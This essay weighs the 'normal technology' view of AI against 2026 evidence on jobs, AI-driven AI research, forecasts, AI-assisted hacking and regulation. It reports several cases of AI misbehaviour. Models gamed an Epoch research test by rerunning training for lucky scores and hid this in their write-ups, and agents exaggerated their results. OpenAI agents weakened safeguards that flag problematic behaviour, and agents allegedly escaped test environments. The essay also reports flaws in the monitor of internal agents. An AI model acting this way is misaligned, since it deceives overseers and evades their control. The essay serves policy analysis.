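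The index leaves out much of what people do at work. Each project comes with a full brief and the necessary files, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team. A client also can't tell in advance which four projects in ten will turn out well, so someone has to check all ten. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

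The slow-adoption argument is most likely to fail first in freelance work, because clients already buy finished products from strangers and don't have to reorganise anything to buy AI-generated work instead.

Employment data from 2026 show some effect on the young and little on everybody else:

- **United States.** In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 percent below that of their peers.
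- **France.** The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

This pattern fits slow adoption. Leaving a junior post empty is about the easiest change a firm can make, while doing without experienced staff means redesigning the work. Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires the "normal technology" essay, points out that employment and pay are still rising for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace early. But employment is a lagging measure, and would look much the same in the first year whether the change was rapid or slow.

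### AI that does AI research

AI laboratories are the most likely exception to slow adoption, because they can use each model to help build the next. Electricity offers no precedent for this, because electric motors couldn't be used to design better ones. If AI took over enough of the work of building models, they might make many years' worth of progress before hospitals and law firms had adapted to the ones they have now.

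Company figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show how much research the models were doing in 2026. OpenAI's are in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Anthropic's are quoted in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person two to four hours, finished by agents without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
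| OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, finished by agents without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. At Anthropic, "leading" a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

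OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. Still, the median researcher surveyed would rather have lost 40 percent of the team's staff than the agents.

Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily make models improve faster. The best evidence on whether they are improving faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted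 for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

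METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, supports the same conclusion. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The pilot covered a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

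*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI examined whether a model can invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. They tried to match a recent human-invented method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Epoch credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

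Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still couldn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

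The Epoch and METR results are compatible, because AI can double the pace of work that people direct even if it can't direct that work itself. But a laboratory doesn't need full automation to extend its lead. If American companies improved at twice the old pace for a year while Chinese companies stayed at the old pace, an American lead worth eight months of progress at the old pace would grow to 20 months. The real gain would be smaller because Chinese companies have research agents too, and they could still copy or steal the results. Even so, many arguments about the race assume a fixed lead of a few months, and that assumption may not hold.

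### 2027 or 2050?

Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, treats METR's assessment as a turning point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the group's forecasts only slightly more.

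Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

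Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend, and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. But these methods rely on much of the same evidence, and METR's report was the largest single influence. They read it as implying that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November. They haven't yet worked out why their model was so wrong.

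In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century.

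The panel's milestone sets a lower standard than beating the very best experts, but AI must meet it in every occupation. That difference can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. The two groups also seem to disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research and how hard the last few abilities will be. The panel answered before METR's findings, so its dates deserve less weight now than they did in the spring. The AI Futures dates depend heavily on one redacted estimate at one company. A sensible government would plan for both sets of dates, so it can't assume it has decades to prepare.

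An early arrival of AGI would make a lasting advantage more plausible, but it doesn't settle the case for racing. Lifland and colleagues argue that the United States should pause or slow down substantially, because companies are not on track to align such a system and China could probably steal the recipe for it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis but clarified its limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to treat a disappointing model such as GPT-5 as proof that they were right, since their claim is about how technology spreads. By the same logic, an impressive model doesn't refute their claim.

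The outline of Narayanan's July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), describes the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In remarks that O'Reilly quoted a year earlier, however, Narayanan had said that even AI capable of improving itself would follow the usual pattern.

In September, Narayanan responded to people who saw the start of an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's figures. He argued that delegating tasks is a long way from automating a whole process, and that automating a process is also different from making faster progress. He pointed to software engineering, where many teams now let AI write almost all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between. His group's tests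 found that agents lacked creativity and judgment, but he did not rely on those findings because newer models might soon overcome such weaknesses.

A simple formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much depends on the size of that human share. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

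If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent the limit would be ten times, and at 99 percent a hundred. So even if Narayanan is right that people will always hold up the process, he could be wrong that nothing dramatic follows. Experiments also need computing power, and better agents may use it more efficiently but don't remove that bottleneck.

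Narayanan now considers the human bottleneck worth protecting by law. He thinks people can stay in control even as AI improves, as long as they take part at enough points. In his view, they would lose that control in a closed loop where AI builds its successor, and he calls such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until this can be done safely. This is a considerable shift from the 2025 essay, which relied mainly on resilience and expressed distrust of special restrictions on AI. It also brings him fairly close to Amodei, who two months later proposed making companies wait before they use a new model to improve others.

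The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may need monitoring soon. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that models' AI research abilities are becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

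### Attackers adopt quickly

If AI's benefits arrive slowly, that leaves time for safeguards only if its harms arrive slowly too. In autumn 2026 there was strong evidence that one kind of harm, AI-assisted hacking, was growing quickly. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to closed ones.

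Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, though nobody has established how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

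The British agency also found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. But most of the measures have been standard advice for years, and a small clinic that hasn't followed them is unlikely to do so in the few weeks it takes criminals to start using a new tool.

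Holding back a closed model can't stop attackers who use open ones, but it does help against those who would have bought resold access. Checks on who uses a closed model therefore matter as well as its release date.

AI companies adopt AI even faster than criminals do. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. This internal use has risks too. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. OpenAI had reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had earlier found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use.

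### A race to deploy

A government persuaded by Jeffrey Ding that national power depends on wide use of AI may start a race to deploy it. Each month before a release would then look like lost time, and measures that slow release would seem even more harmful than in a race to build AGI.

American export policy already leans this way. In July 2025, on the day the AI Action Plan was released, Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and to help the selected groups get federal financing. It was partly meant to keep other countries from depending on the technology of America's adversaries. But *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Trump still talked about a single prize when he spoke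 at the United Nations in September 2026.

The best argument for haste is that early sales can lock in customers. A ministry that builds its services on one country's models and cloud contracts will find it expensive to switch, and Chinese companies offer cheap open models to the same customers. In that market a few months could matter, even if the buyer's economy needs 20 years to make full use of what it bought.

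This argument supports selling AI abroad, but it doesn't justify skipping tests. Foreign buyers can start with last year's models, which most are still learning to use. A model that fails in a foreign hospital would also damage the seller's reputation in other markets. Trump's order seems to reflect this concern, because it includes security measures for the models in each package. Ding's theory doesn't specifically support an export drive either, since his evidence is about skills and adoption at home.

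### Do safety rules slow adoption?

The nearest evidence comes from American hospitals, which had to decide whether to replace paper with electronic medical records under privacy laws that differed by state. Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that laws limiting how hospitals could share patient information cut adoption of electronic records by more than 24 percent, although supporters had expected the laws to speed adoption by winning patients' trust. Much of the value of an electronic record lies in sending it to another hospital, and the laws made that harder.

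Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) reached a more hopeful result in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, a later study of the networks that hospitals use to exchange records. They found that privacy laws alone tended to hold these networks back, but that more networks developed where states combined financial incentives with a requirement for patients' consent.

These findings count against broad claims on either side. A rule that stops users from doing the most valuable thing with a technology will slow its spread, even if it increases trust. Safety tests on a frontier model before its release don't restrict a hospital in that way, and may even save it work. Epoch's staff had to check every result their agents reported because the agents had exaggerated, and Owen and Bye concluded that this undercut the value of using AI for research. A customer who could rely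 on an outside audit would have less to check, but nobody has yet measured whether such audits make hospitals or banks adopt a model sooner.
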